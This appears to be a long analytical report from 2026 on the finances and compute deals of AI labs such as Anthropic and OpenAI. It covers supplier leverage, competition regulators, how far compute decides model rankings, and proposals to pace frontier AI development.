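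OpenAI's projected cash burn fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, although its planned compute rose over the year. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction, so not all of the spending reduces OpenAI's cash flow. But OpenAI will have to pay those partners later through rent and cloud fees, some of them due after 2030.

Growth of 77% a year is demanding but plausible, since it matches the growth Deutscher reports for the year to September 2026. If revenue grew by 60% a year instead, OpenAI would take in about $190 billion less by the end of 2030, and its cash burn could approach $470 billion if it didn't cut its spending. But it could cut a lot, since Bernstein estimates that its disclosed deals account for only $614 billion of the $856 billion.

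Investors have supplied about half of the $278 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and $11 billion in early November, and it may get another $9 billion in the current round, Deutscher reports. The round values the company at $1.25 trillion. If the round fills, OpenAI will still need about $136 billion by 2030, somewhat more than Anthropic raised in November. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, so it will seek that money after investors have bought a large amount of Anthropic's stock.

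The two labs' revenues are hard to compare. OpenAI ended September with $50 billion of "net" annualized revenue, while Anthropic reported $81 billion a month later. Fortune warned in August that the companies may not calculate annualized revenue the same way. For example, they may count sales through cloud partners differently. If a customer pays the partner $100 and the partner keeps $20, the lab can report $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, or just $80 of revenue. The lab has the same amount to spend on compute either way, but its revenue looks larger under the first method. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may therefore be smaller than $31 billion.

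### Google's and Meta's other businesses

Google and Meta can pay for AI with profits from advertising and other businesses. Alphabet brought in about $42 billion of cash from its operations in the third quarter, compared with Anthropic's cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half. Meta's existing contracts require it to pay $121.4 billion in 2027, or about 47% of its current annual revenue, whereas Anthropic's payments for the coming year are 87% of its run rate. If demand for AI models disappointed, people would still use Search and Instagram, and the companies could use many of the chips to choose which ads and posts to show.

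They still rely on outside investors, though. Alphabet's capital expenditure now exceeds the cash from its operations, and it had already announced plans in the spring to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). But Alphabet's lenders can rely on profits it already makes, while Anthropic and OpenAI ask lenders to rely mainly on growth that hasn't happened yet.

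The Bank of England has warned that growing AI-related debt could threaten financial stability, because a fall in the value of AI companies would hurt lenders as well as shareholders.

Anthropic's arrangements with Broadcom and Google show how losses could spread. Broadcom bought shares in Anthropic in November, supplies the company's chips and guarantees the debt that pays for them. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom could at once lose a customer, see its Anthropic shares fall in value and owe lenders up to $29 billion. Google would face similar losses, since it also owns shares in Anthropic, sells it compute and guarantees the rent on its data centers.

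## What power do suppliers have over the labs that rent from them?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, own shares in it and sell models that compete with Claude. Company documents show that cloud providers have learned a lot about labs' plans through such partnerships. Outsiders have not documented a case of a provider holding back compute to help its own models. Suppliers currently have more bargaining power than the labs because compute is scarce and they could easily rent the same machines to another customer.

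### Who plays which role

Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that the three companies' interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own, KSL reports. The table lists the main roles of six companies. A reseller offers a lab's models through its own cloud, and a guarantor has promised to cover some of a lab's rent or debt.

| Company | Role towards Anthropic | Role towards OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
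| Google | Supplier, shareholder, guarantor, customer, reseller, rival | Rival, and a cloud supplier since 2025 |
| Amazon | Supplier, shareholder, customer, reseller, rival | Supplier, shareholder, rival |
| Microsoft | Supplier, shareholder, customer, reseller, rival | Supplier, shareholder, customer, reseller, rival |
| SpaceX | Supplier, rival | Rival |
| Nvidia | Chip supplier, shareholder | Chip supplier, shareholder, guarantor |
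| Broadcom | Chip supplier, shareholder, guarantor | Chip supplier |

Nvidia may become a rival too. It is reportedly developing open models to compete with Anthropic's, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom are major suppliers to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in a shortage each can influence which lab gets capacity first. But Anthropic depends more on its rivals than OpenAI does. Google's and Amazon's deals make up about 74% of the capacity in The Information's September tally. OpenAI's largest supplier is Oracle, which has about 41% of OpenAI's priced contracts and doesn't develop frontier models.

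Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in June, and a contract limits its stake to 15%, according to Fortune (2026). In April, Google committed up to $40 billion more, of which $30 billion depends on milestones. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Amazon had invested $8 billion and in April promised up to $25 billion more, according to InterCapital.

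Some of this money returns to the investors as cloud fees. In 2023, Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, and Amazon was investing up to the same amount in Anthropic. Now Amazon's maximum investment of $33 billion would cover only a third of the $100 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Anthropic has to pay most of the rest from its revenue or with other investors' money.

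Owning shares gives these companies little control over Anthropic. Its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's prospectus. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Suppliers' power over Anthropic therefore comes mostly from their contracts and the chips they control.

### How a supplier could use its position

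The best evidence of suppliers' power concerns information. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) is a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered all five companies to hand over internal documents, but most of the study's examples omit company names, so outsiders can't tell which company did what in those cases.

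One cloud provider called its partnership a "crystal ball" for predicting what computing infrastructure AI would need. Another document shows a provider receiving weekly updates on its partner's revenue and customers. At least one provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other, which a respondent described as the main way technical knowledge was passed on.

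The labs agreed to much of this sharing, and they got technical help and cheaper compute in return. The documents also date from before October 2024, so current contracts may be stricter. But Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could learn about its business and compute needs and use this to compete with it, Forlini reports. The prospectus has made Anthropic's total orders public, so suppliers' advantage now comes from knowing details such as when a lab suddenly needs more chips and what it uses them for.

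Anthropic also warned that these suppliers could put their own compute needs first. A supplier could do so without breaking a contract. Amazon, for example, promised "up to" 5 gigawatts, so if chips were short it might deliver the later capacity slowly and use the chips for its own models.

In the closest documented case, The Information reported in October 2024 that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. Microsoft had told investors that July that it was short of AI capacity, which could explain the delay without favoritism. Favoritism would be hard to prove because a lab would see only late servers in either case.

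A supplier could also raise its prices. Anthropic's large contracts limit this risk for the compute they cover, but not for the $150 billion to $175 billion of spending without a fixed price. A 10% price increase on that spending would cost Anthropic another $15 billion to $17.5 billion.

Anthropic has already paid a lot for compute it needed quickly because it had too little under contract. If the $5.0 billion of short-term compute that Rijo reports for the third quarter was twice as expensive as multi-year capacity, the same compute would have cost $2.5 billion under a long contract, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion instead of a loss. High prices in a shortage don't show that a supplier abused its position.

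The most drastic step a supplier could take would be to end a contract. SpaceX has the clearest right to do so, with 90 days' notice from early 2027. If it did, Anthropic would have three months to replace perhaps a gigawatt of capacity, which no single supplier could easily provide that quickly.

A cloud provider can also control how a lab sells its models. At least one contract in the FTC study effectively prevented the lab from releasing a new model through its own service before it was available on the partner's cloud.

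### What holds suppliers back

Suppliers need the labs' orders to justify what they are building. Anthropic's minimum commitment is about 21% of Google Cloud's contracted future revenue, and OpenAI's contract could be as much as 45% of Oracle's. Labs also help suppliers design and sell their own chips. FTC staff found that at least one cloud provider wanted to make sure a leading lab didn't train only on a competitor's chips.

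But this protects the labs less while compute is scarce. One provider in the FTC study noted that it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself if its partner couldn't pay. A supplier with many empty data centers would have to treat its largest tenant much more carefully.

Minimum payments protect suppliers more than labs, but they also make it costly for a supplier to break the contract, because a serious breach can release Anthropic from the remaining payments.

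Suppliers that own shares in Anthropic have a financial reason to keep it healthy. If Google still owns 10% of Anthropic, its stake would be worth $175 billion at the first-day valuation of $1.75 trillion. If Google could raise prices by 10% on the whole $121.3 billion minimum, it would earn another $12 billion, but a 7% fall in Anthropic's value would cancel that gain.

Google's shares in Anthropic are a weaker protection against Google favoring Gemini. If slower deliveries to Anthropic moved enough customers from Claude to Gemini, Google could gain more from Gemini than it lost on its shares. How far the labs can trust their suppliers therefore depends on whether Google, Amazon and Microsoft expect to make more money from their own models or from helping others sell theirs.

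### How the labs reduce their dependence

Running models on several kinds of chips makes it easier for a lab to refuse a high price. Forlini reports that Anthropic built software that assigns work across its four families of chips, and told investors this took years of significant investment.

Moving is hard without such software because programs that control AI chips usually work on only one kind of chip. Nvidia's CUDA and Amazon's Neuron, for example, each run only on their maker's chips. Even changing clouds takes time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud, and the FTC staff found that changes to OpenAI's public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

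Using four kinds of chips doesn't help Anthropic if no supplier has enough to spare. Anthropic could probably move some work away from Google if prices rose, but it couldn't replace five gigawatts of TPUs within a few months.

Anthropic is also leasing chips and dedicated data centers through Anthropic Direct. This makes it less dependent on cloud companies but more dependent on landlords, lenders and Broadcom. Google still designs the TPUs and guarantees the rent at some of the buildings, but TPUs in a building that Anthropic controls are harder for Google to take back than TPUs in Google's own cloud.

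OpenAI has gone further by designing a chip with Broadcom. Owning the design lets it fit the chip to its models and avoid Nvidia's profit margin, but it still needs Broadcom's engineers and a manufacturer. Anthropic has reportedly considered designing a chip too. Both labs would probably still rely on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, including those of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

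OpenAI has shown that a lab can get out of a restrictive partnership. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider when the two companies extended their deal in 2023, and OpenAI has since signed large contracts with Oracle, Amazon and others. It could do so partly because those companies wanted its business enough to build for it.

### What is left for smaller labs and universities

Dylan Patel's forecasts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of new capacity would leave roughly 21 gigawatts for other buyers in 2026 and 25 to 30 in 2027. If the two labs took as much in 2028 as Patel thinks possible, that would fall to between 14 and 21 gigawatts. Google, Meta and other large companies would use much of the remainder themselves.

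The main difficulty for smaller buyers is committing to years of payments. At the price Anthropic pays Lambda, a company such as the French lab Mistral would owe about $10 billion for 100 megawatts over six years. Buyers who can't sign for that long pay more. Around the time of the FTC study, Google publicly offered customers who committed for three years about 56% off some AI machines.

During the GPU shortage in 2023, some developers waited months to rent chips. One cloud provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed many GPUs briefly and couldn't sign long deals. A provider also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs, and that this encouraged hoarding.

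A well-funded newcomer can still rent compute. The startup Reflection AI, for example, pays SpaceX $1.8 billion a year. Universities can't pay on that scale. Renting 1,000 GPUs for a year would cost about $46 million at the rate Anthropic agreed with SpaceX in May, and about $101 million at the rate Google pays. Universities can use older chips or smaller clusters, which are enough for many experiments but not for training a frontier model.

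Suppliers use long contracts to borrow money for data centers that might not otherwise be built, so a large order can add to total capacity when financing is the limit. Large orders hurt smaller labs most when chips or power are the limit, because they then mostly determine who gets the existing supply.

### What competition authorities have done

In a study announced on January 17, 2025, FTC staff warned that partnerships between cloud providers and AI labs could limit other developers' access to compute, make it harder for labs to change suppliers and give the providers sensitive information (FTC, 2025). The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or measure the effect on competition.

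Two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the study but objected to these warnings. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called them speculation and argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions. That is a fair criticism of the predictions, but not of the internal documents the staff quoted. Ferguson also wrote that the FTC should make sure large technology companies don't control AI developers to protect themselves from competition.

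Ferguson became the FTC's chairman later that month. In September 2026, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation is about dangers to consumers, not the labs' deals with suppliers, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. That July, the CMA finished a separate investigation of the cloud market and concluded that competition was not working well, according to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*.

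On October 16, 2026, the CMA said it wanted Amazon and Microsoft to do more about the remaining barriers to switching clouds and using several, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* that both companies had already cut the fees customers pay to move to another cloud. Lower fees would help Anthropic and OpenAI only a little, because their minimum payments and chip-specific software are much larger obstacles.

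On the same day, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would allow the regulator to set special rules for the company (*Proposed decision*, 2026). According to Ingham's *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (2026), the CMA's concerns include bundling and the position of rivals to Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Rules on bundling could help Anthropic and OpenAI sell assistants to companies that use Microsoft's software, but they wouldn't directly change what either lab pays for compute.

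## Does the lab with more computing power build the better model?

More compute helps a lab improve its own models, but OpenAI has only about 1.4 times Anthropic's operating capacity, which is too small a lead to determine which of them has the better model. In November 2026, their top models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Labs with much less compute tend to trail the leaders, but only by a few months.

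### How compute improves a model

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Researchers call its average error the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. A lab can predict this gain before it pays for the training run, but each further 11% cut takes ten times as much compute as the last.

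Test scores can show the same pattern. In July 2024, Meta released three sizes of its Llama 3.1 model, all trained on about the same amount of text. In Epoch AI's data, the smallest scores 115 on the ECI, the middle one 125 and the largest 129. The middle model used about nine times as much training compute as the smallest and scored 10 points higher. The largest used about six times as much as the middle one and scored 3.5 points higher, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

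Labs now also spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a math problem or a programming task many times, a grader checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Labs used this method to build "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. Since then the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

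Reasoning models may not explain all of that acceleration. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and says only that the two roughly coincide.

Longer reasoning also uses compute each time someone asks a question. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached the top score of 65 on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and wrote almost four times as much text as the median model. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put the cost of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, at $2.75 per task. The increase is about tenfold, but the comparison is rough because the firm has since changed its tests.

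The newest use of compute is running AI agents that do research. In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. When GPT-6 Astra came out that September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it the intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. If agents can do useful research, a lab with more chips can in effect employ more researchers.

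So far the agents seem better at carrying out research than at planning it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The best models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments. In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither met its standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

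### How much is 1.4 times the compute worth?

Under the 2020 formula, a lab that uses 1.4 times as much compute in a training run gets a loss about 1.7% lower. This advantage is small, and a lab with more chips may not get it, because it may use the extra chips for something else.

A second estimate covers the newer uses of compute too. If OpenAI's computing capacity triples in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's forecast, a 1.4-fold lead is less than four months of growth:

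ln(1.4) / ln(3) = 0.31 years

The best ECI score rises by about 4 points in that time. Some of the rise comes from better methods, so the extra compute is probably worth less than 4 points. The 90% range for a top model's score typically extends about 3 points either way, so the index could easily fail to show an advantage of this size.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 2.7 times as much compute as xAI. By the same method, that should give OpenAI a lead of up to 13 points. In August 2026, OpenAI's best model led xAI's by 5.6 points, so xAI was much closer than expected from compute alone.

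### Capability rankings set against compute

The latest complete set of scores for all five labs runs to mid-August 2026. The table compares these scores with the compute each lab was using at the end of 2025, when some of the work on these models was probably under way. Compute is in millions of H100-equivalents, and a dash means there is no comparable estimate.

| Lab | Compute used, end of 2025 | Best model by mid-August 2026 | ECI score | 90% range |
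|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Meta | 1.00 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 |
| xAI | 0.64 | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| Moonshot (China) | – | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Alibaba (China) | – | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |

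The three US labs with the most compute also have the three highest scores among the five, but in a different order. Anthropic scores highest with two thirds of OpenAI's compute. The rank correlation between compute and score is 0.6, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. With only five companies, this is weak evidence that labs with more compute build better models. If compute had no effect, the two orders would still match at least this well about 18% of the time.

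Moonshot's result is harder to explain if compute decides everything. US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the best chips, and Moonshot is much smaller than Google, yet its Kimi K3 scored about the same as Google's best model. Kimi K3 was still a little over four months behind the frontier, since it came out in mid-July and OpenAI had released a better model in early March. Chinese models may be further behind in some fields. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity the best model with freely downloadable weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind.

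The top scores rose quickly in the autumn. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 166. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra later roughly matched it. By then, OpenAI had about 5 gigawatts of computing capacity in operation and Anthropic had more than 3.5.

A lead also doesn't last as long as it once did. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Leads seem more likely to have shortened because several labs now have enough compute to catch up with each new model than because compute matters less.

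### Why the rankings say little about compute

Part of the problem is that labs announce computing capacity long before they can use it. Latent Space calls GPT-6 Astra the first model from Stargate, which OpenAI had announced 20 months earlier. Much of the capacity that Anthropic ordered in 2026 will arrive in 2027 or later, so those deals can't have had much effect on Fable 5.2. OpenAI's goal of 30 gigawatts is even less relevant to a ranking from 2026.

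Scores also depend on which models a lab has chosen to release. In early September, Google's best recent score was 157, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its line of faster and cheaper models. About six weeks later, Gemini 4 Argon scored 9 points higher, a gain that takes the frontier almost eight months. Google can't have added eight months' worth of compute in six weeks, so its low place in August reflects its release schedule more than its chips.

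*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that outsiders couldn't test Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, because Anthropic never released it publicly. The public could use Fable 5, but its safety filters flagged about 8% of the Intelligence Index's tasks, which went to an older model instead, so Fable 5's score partly reflects the older model's performance.

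Scores on the index also change over time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra an ECI score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By late October, their scores were 169 and 166. The models hadn't changed, so Epoch had presumably added or updated test results. Astra's 3-point increase was as large as the gap between Google and the leaders that month.

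Other tests rank the labs differently. Lee found that Astra was well ahead in math but 3 points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields where it expects AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite poor results in software engineering, while Fable 5.2 was capable but expensive.

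Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests whether agents can investigate a client's records and prepare reliable tax work. Fable 5.2 passed 15.6% of attempts, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 12.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra 9.2%. Alibaba's Qwen 4 Max followed at 8.8%, then Meta's Muse Wonder at 6% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 5%. Judging by this test alone, compute looks almost irrelevant among the top four.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that labs sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. A lab that does more of this would rank higher without having a more useful model. Labs can also raise a model's score by having it reason longer during the test, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2, so a ranking partly measures how much compute each model used on its answers.

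### What the labs use their compute for

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of this went to serving customers, by the company's estimate, and most went to research and development. Serving customers therefore cost less than $3.0 billion, or 18% of revenue. Anthropic's revenue easily covers that cost, and its heavy compute spending is mainly a choice to invest in future models.

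The best figure for OpenAI is an older estimate from Epoch AI, published in 2025. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. Research therefore made up roughly 70% of the total, a share similar to Anthropic's. Most of the research money was probably spent on experiments and unreleased models, and only a small part on the final training runs of the models OpenAI sold.

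OpenAI's research share may have fallen since then. ChatGPT has a very large number of free users, who need compute but bring in little money. If Anthropic still uses two thirds of its compute for research, its 3.5 gigawatts provide about 2.3 gigawatts for that purpose. OpenAI would match this by using 47% of its 5 gigawatts:

(3.5 × 2/3) / 5 = 47%

If OpenAI's research share is below 47%, Anthropic has more compute for research despite having less in total. If the share is still 70%, OpenAI has 3.5 gigawatts for research, 1.5 times as much as Anthropic. The calculation assumes that research and serving cost the same per gigawatt, which may not be true if Anthropic runs them on different chips.

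The share of compute a lab uses for research matters because that compute determines how many ideas the lab can test and how large its next model can be. Chips that serve customers contribute much less to the next model, but they earn the money to buy more chips. Labs can also move some chips between the two jobs. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, so chips that serve customers during the day can run it at night.

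Even so, the split helps explain how Anthropic kept up with OpenAI, which had more compute but probably had to use more of it on free users.

### What a shortage does

In its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", Forlini reports. When a lab runs short of compute, it can limit its customers, hold back a product or take chips away from research.

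Customers first notice a shortage of computing power when they run into limits. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits on Claude for subscribers, partly because some people were running Claude Code around the clock. Peak-hour slowdowns followed in spring 2026. OpenAI restricted image generation in ChatGPT in March 2025, when demand for a new version of the feature overwhelmed its GPUs.

Labs that are short of computing power sometimes release models late or to only a few people. Altman wrote in February 2025 that OpenAI had run out of GPUs, so it first offered GPT-4.5 only to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Customers on the cheaper plan had to wait until the company added tens of thousands of GPUs. In March, OpenAI postponed its image generator for free users.

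Lost customers are harder to document, because a company that moves from Claude to ChatGPT rarely says publicly whether it left over usage limits, price or quality. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, but GPT-6 Astra and price cuts may explain more of the slowdown than a lack of capacity does. The best evidence that Anthropic feared losing customers is that it bought expensive short-term compute that quarter.

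A shortage of compute for customers doesn't always slow research. Anthropic struggled to meet demand in the first half of 2026, yet it spent less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers. In June, it released Fable 5, which took first place on the ECI. It could have eased the shortage by moving chips from research to customers, but that might have delayed or weakened its next model. If a lab made the opposite choice, its shortage would be less visible, since users can't tell that a model would have been better with more experiments.

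Longer reasoning makes the problem worse. A customer who lets Fable 5.2 reason at length can tie up far more capacity per task than with an earlier Claude, so the same chips serve fewer people. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reports that Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, but that is the price per token, and longer reasoning uses more tokens.

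### Better algorithms reduce the need for compute

Labs keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. An early example is Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind described in 2022. It was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and was trained on about four times as much text. It used the same training compute as Gopher but did better on most tests.

More recent gains have come quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, with an ECI score of 149. At the end of July, an updated version of V4 Flash, the smaller model in the same family, scored 154. The two models' error ranges don't overlap. DeepSeek may have used more compute to train the update, but the smaller model is cheaper to run.

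Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 about six weeks after Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 is cheaper to run and better at many tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Prices show a similar pattern across companies. In July, Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 came within three points of Fable 5 on its index at $0.94 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point at $1.04. Both prices are a little over a third of Fable 5's $2.75. Prices aren't a direct measure of compute, though, because they include profit margins and the labs are in a price war.

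A lab can make up for having less computing power if it knows a better method that its rivals don't. Anthropic could do as much with 3.5 gigawatts as OpenAI does with 5 if its methods needed 30% less compute. Gains of that size are common enough to make OpenAI's current advantage fragile.

But secret methods tend to spread. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and competitors can study a released model or train on its answers. Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", meaning it runs data through some of the same layers more than once. By November 20, the startup Thinking Machines had released a small looped model with downloadable weights, Artificial Analysis reports. Thinking Machines may not have copied OpenAI, since researchers had published the basic idea years before. Once every lab uses a method, the lab with 1.4 times the chips again has 1.4 times the useful compute.

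Greater efficiency can also increase demand for compute. Kan and colleagues point out that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Suppose a business has 1,000 tasks a day that are each worth more than $20, and another 3,000 worth between $10 and $20. At $20 per task, it gives the AI 1,000 tasks and spends $20,000. If better algorithms halve the compute each task needs and the price falls to $10, the business gives the AI all 4,000 tasks, which doubles both its spending, to $40,000, and its total compute use.

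In research too, a method that halves the compute an experiment needs lets a lab run twice as many experiments on the chips it has, and each extra gigawatt supports twice as many as before. Finding such methods also takes compute, since researchers have to try many ideas and then check at large scale that the best ones still work. A lab with more compute for research can therefore expect to find more of them, though Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot have shown that it won't find them all.

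## Do the commitments make it harder to slow AI development?

Fixed computing bills give a lab another reason to keep improving its models. But the waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in November 2026 would cost much less than the bills due during it. A long pause would be far harder for a lab to afford if it paused alone.

The worry is that these contracts make it harder for a lab to wait while it checks whether a new model is safe, because it owes the money whether or not its business grows. Anthropic's payments are $70.7 billion in the year starting October 2026, then average $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. To cover them, it needs much more revenue, and to get that revenue it has to offer better models.

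### How much pressure the contracts add

The payments require Anthropic to grow, though not immediately. If its revenue stayed flat, its cash would probably last until about 2030. Its margins would suffer well before that, as Kahn warned, and shareholders who valued the company at about $1.5 trillion expect it to grow. OpenAI is under more pressure because its plan requires $278 billion of outside money by 2030, but it hasn't yet signed contracts for all the compute the plan calls for.

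Growth also depends partly on better models. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, when OpenAI released a strong competitor. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's core business plan in its October prospectus is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, a limit on AI improving itself would restrict how Anthropic expects to earn the money to pay its bills.

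Customers can choose among competing models, so a lab's revenue depends on how its models compare with its rivals'. A lab loses much less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too. Competition also doesn't depend on the contracts, since Google and Meta can pay for their chips out of advertising profits and are still racing to build better models. The commitments probably add to the competitive pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI, which would exist without them.

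### The proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up. He called for pacing, which meant slowing the growth of AI's capabilities without halting training.

On November 30, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Labs would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and give independent evaluators the access that employees have. Governments could block the training or use of models whose safety hadn't kept up with their capabilities. A "speed limit" would require labs to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

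Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use it immediately, Parekh reports. Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November until at least January. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse.

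OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, but a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty.

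A limit on capability could affect the compute contracts much more than a wait would. A wait slows part of a lab's research for weeks or months, while a limit could last for years. A lab that had reached the limit could still use its chips to serve customers, but it would have less use for the capacity it had ordered to train larger models. It would probably still have to pay for that capacity. For example, it isn't clear that a legal limit on training would release Anthropic from its minimum payments to Amazon.

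### What a 60-day wait would cost

Anthropic's obligations for the coming year work out as follows for the two lengths of wait that Amodei suggested:

60 days: $70.7 billion × 60 / 365 = $11.6 billion

90 days: $70.7 billion × 90 / 365 = $17.4 billion

Anthropic owes this money whether it waits or not. The sums would be the cost of waiting only if all its chips sat idle, and Amodei's rule doesn't require any of them to be idle. Anthropic can keep using the chips to serve customers, and its researchers can keep developing new models with the help of older ones. At October's run rate, customers would pay Anthropic $13.3 billion over 60 days and $20.0 billion over 90, more than it owes for the same periods.

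The real cost is slower research. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reports. Suppose that existing models double the speed of research and that a new one would make it 2.5 times as fast as unaided work. The 2.5 is invented, but it shows how the cost arises:

delay = wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

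60 × (1 − 2 / 2.5) = 12 days

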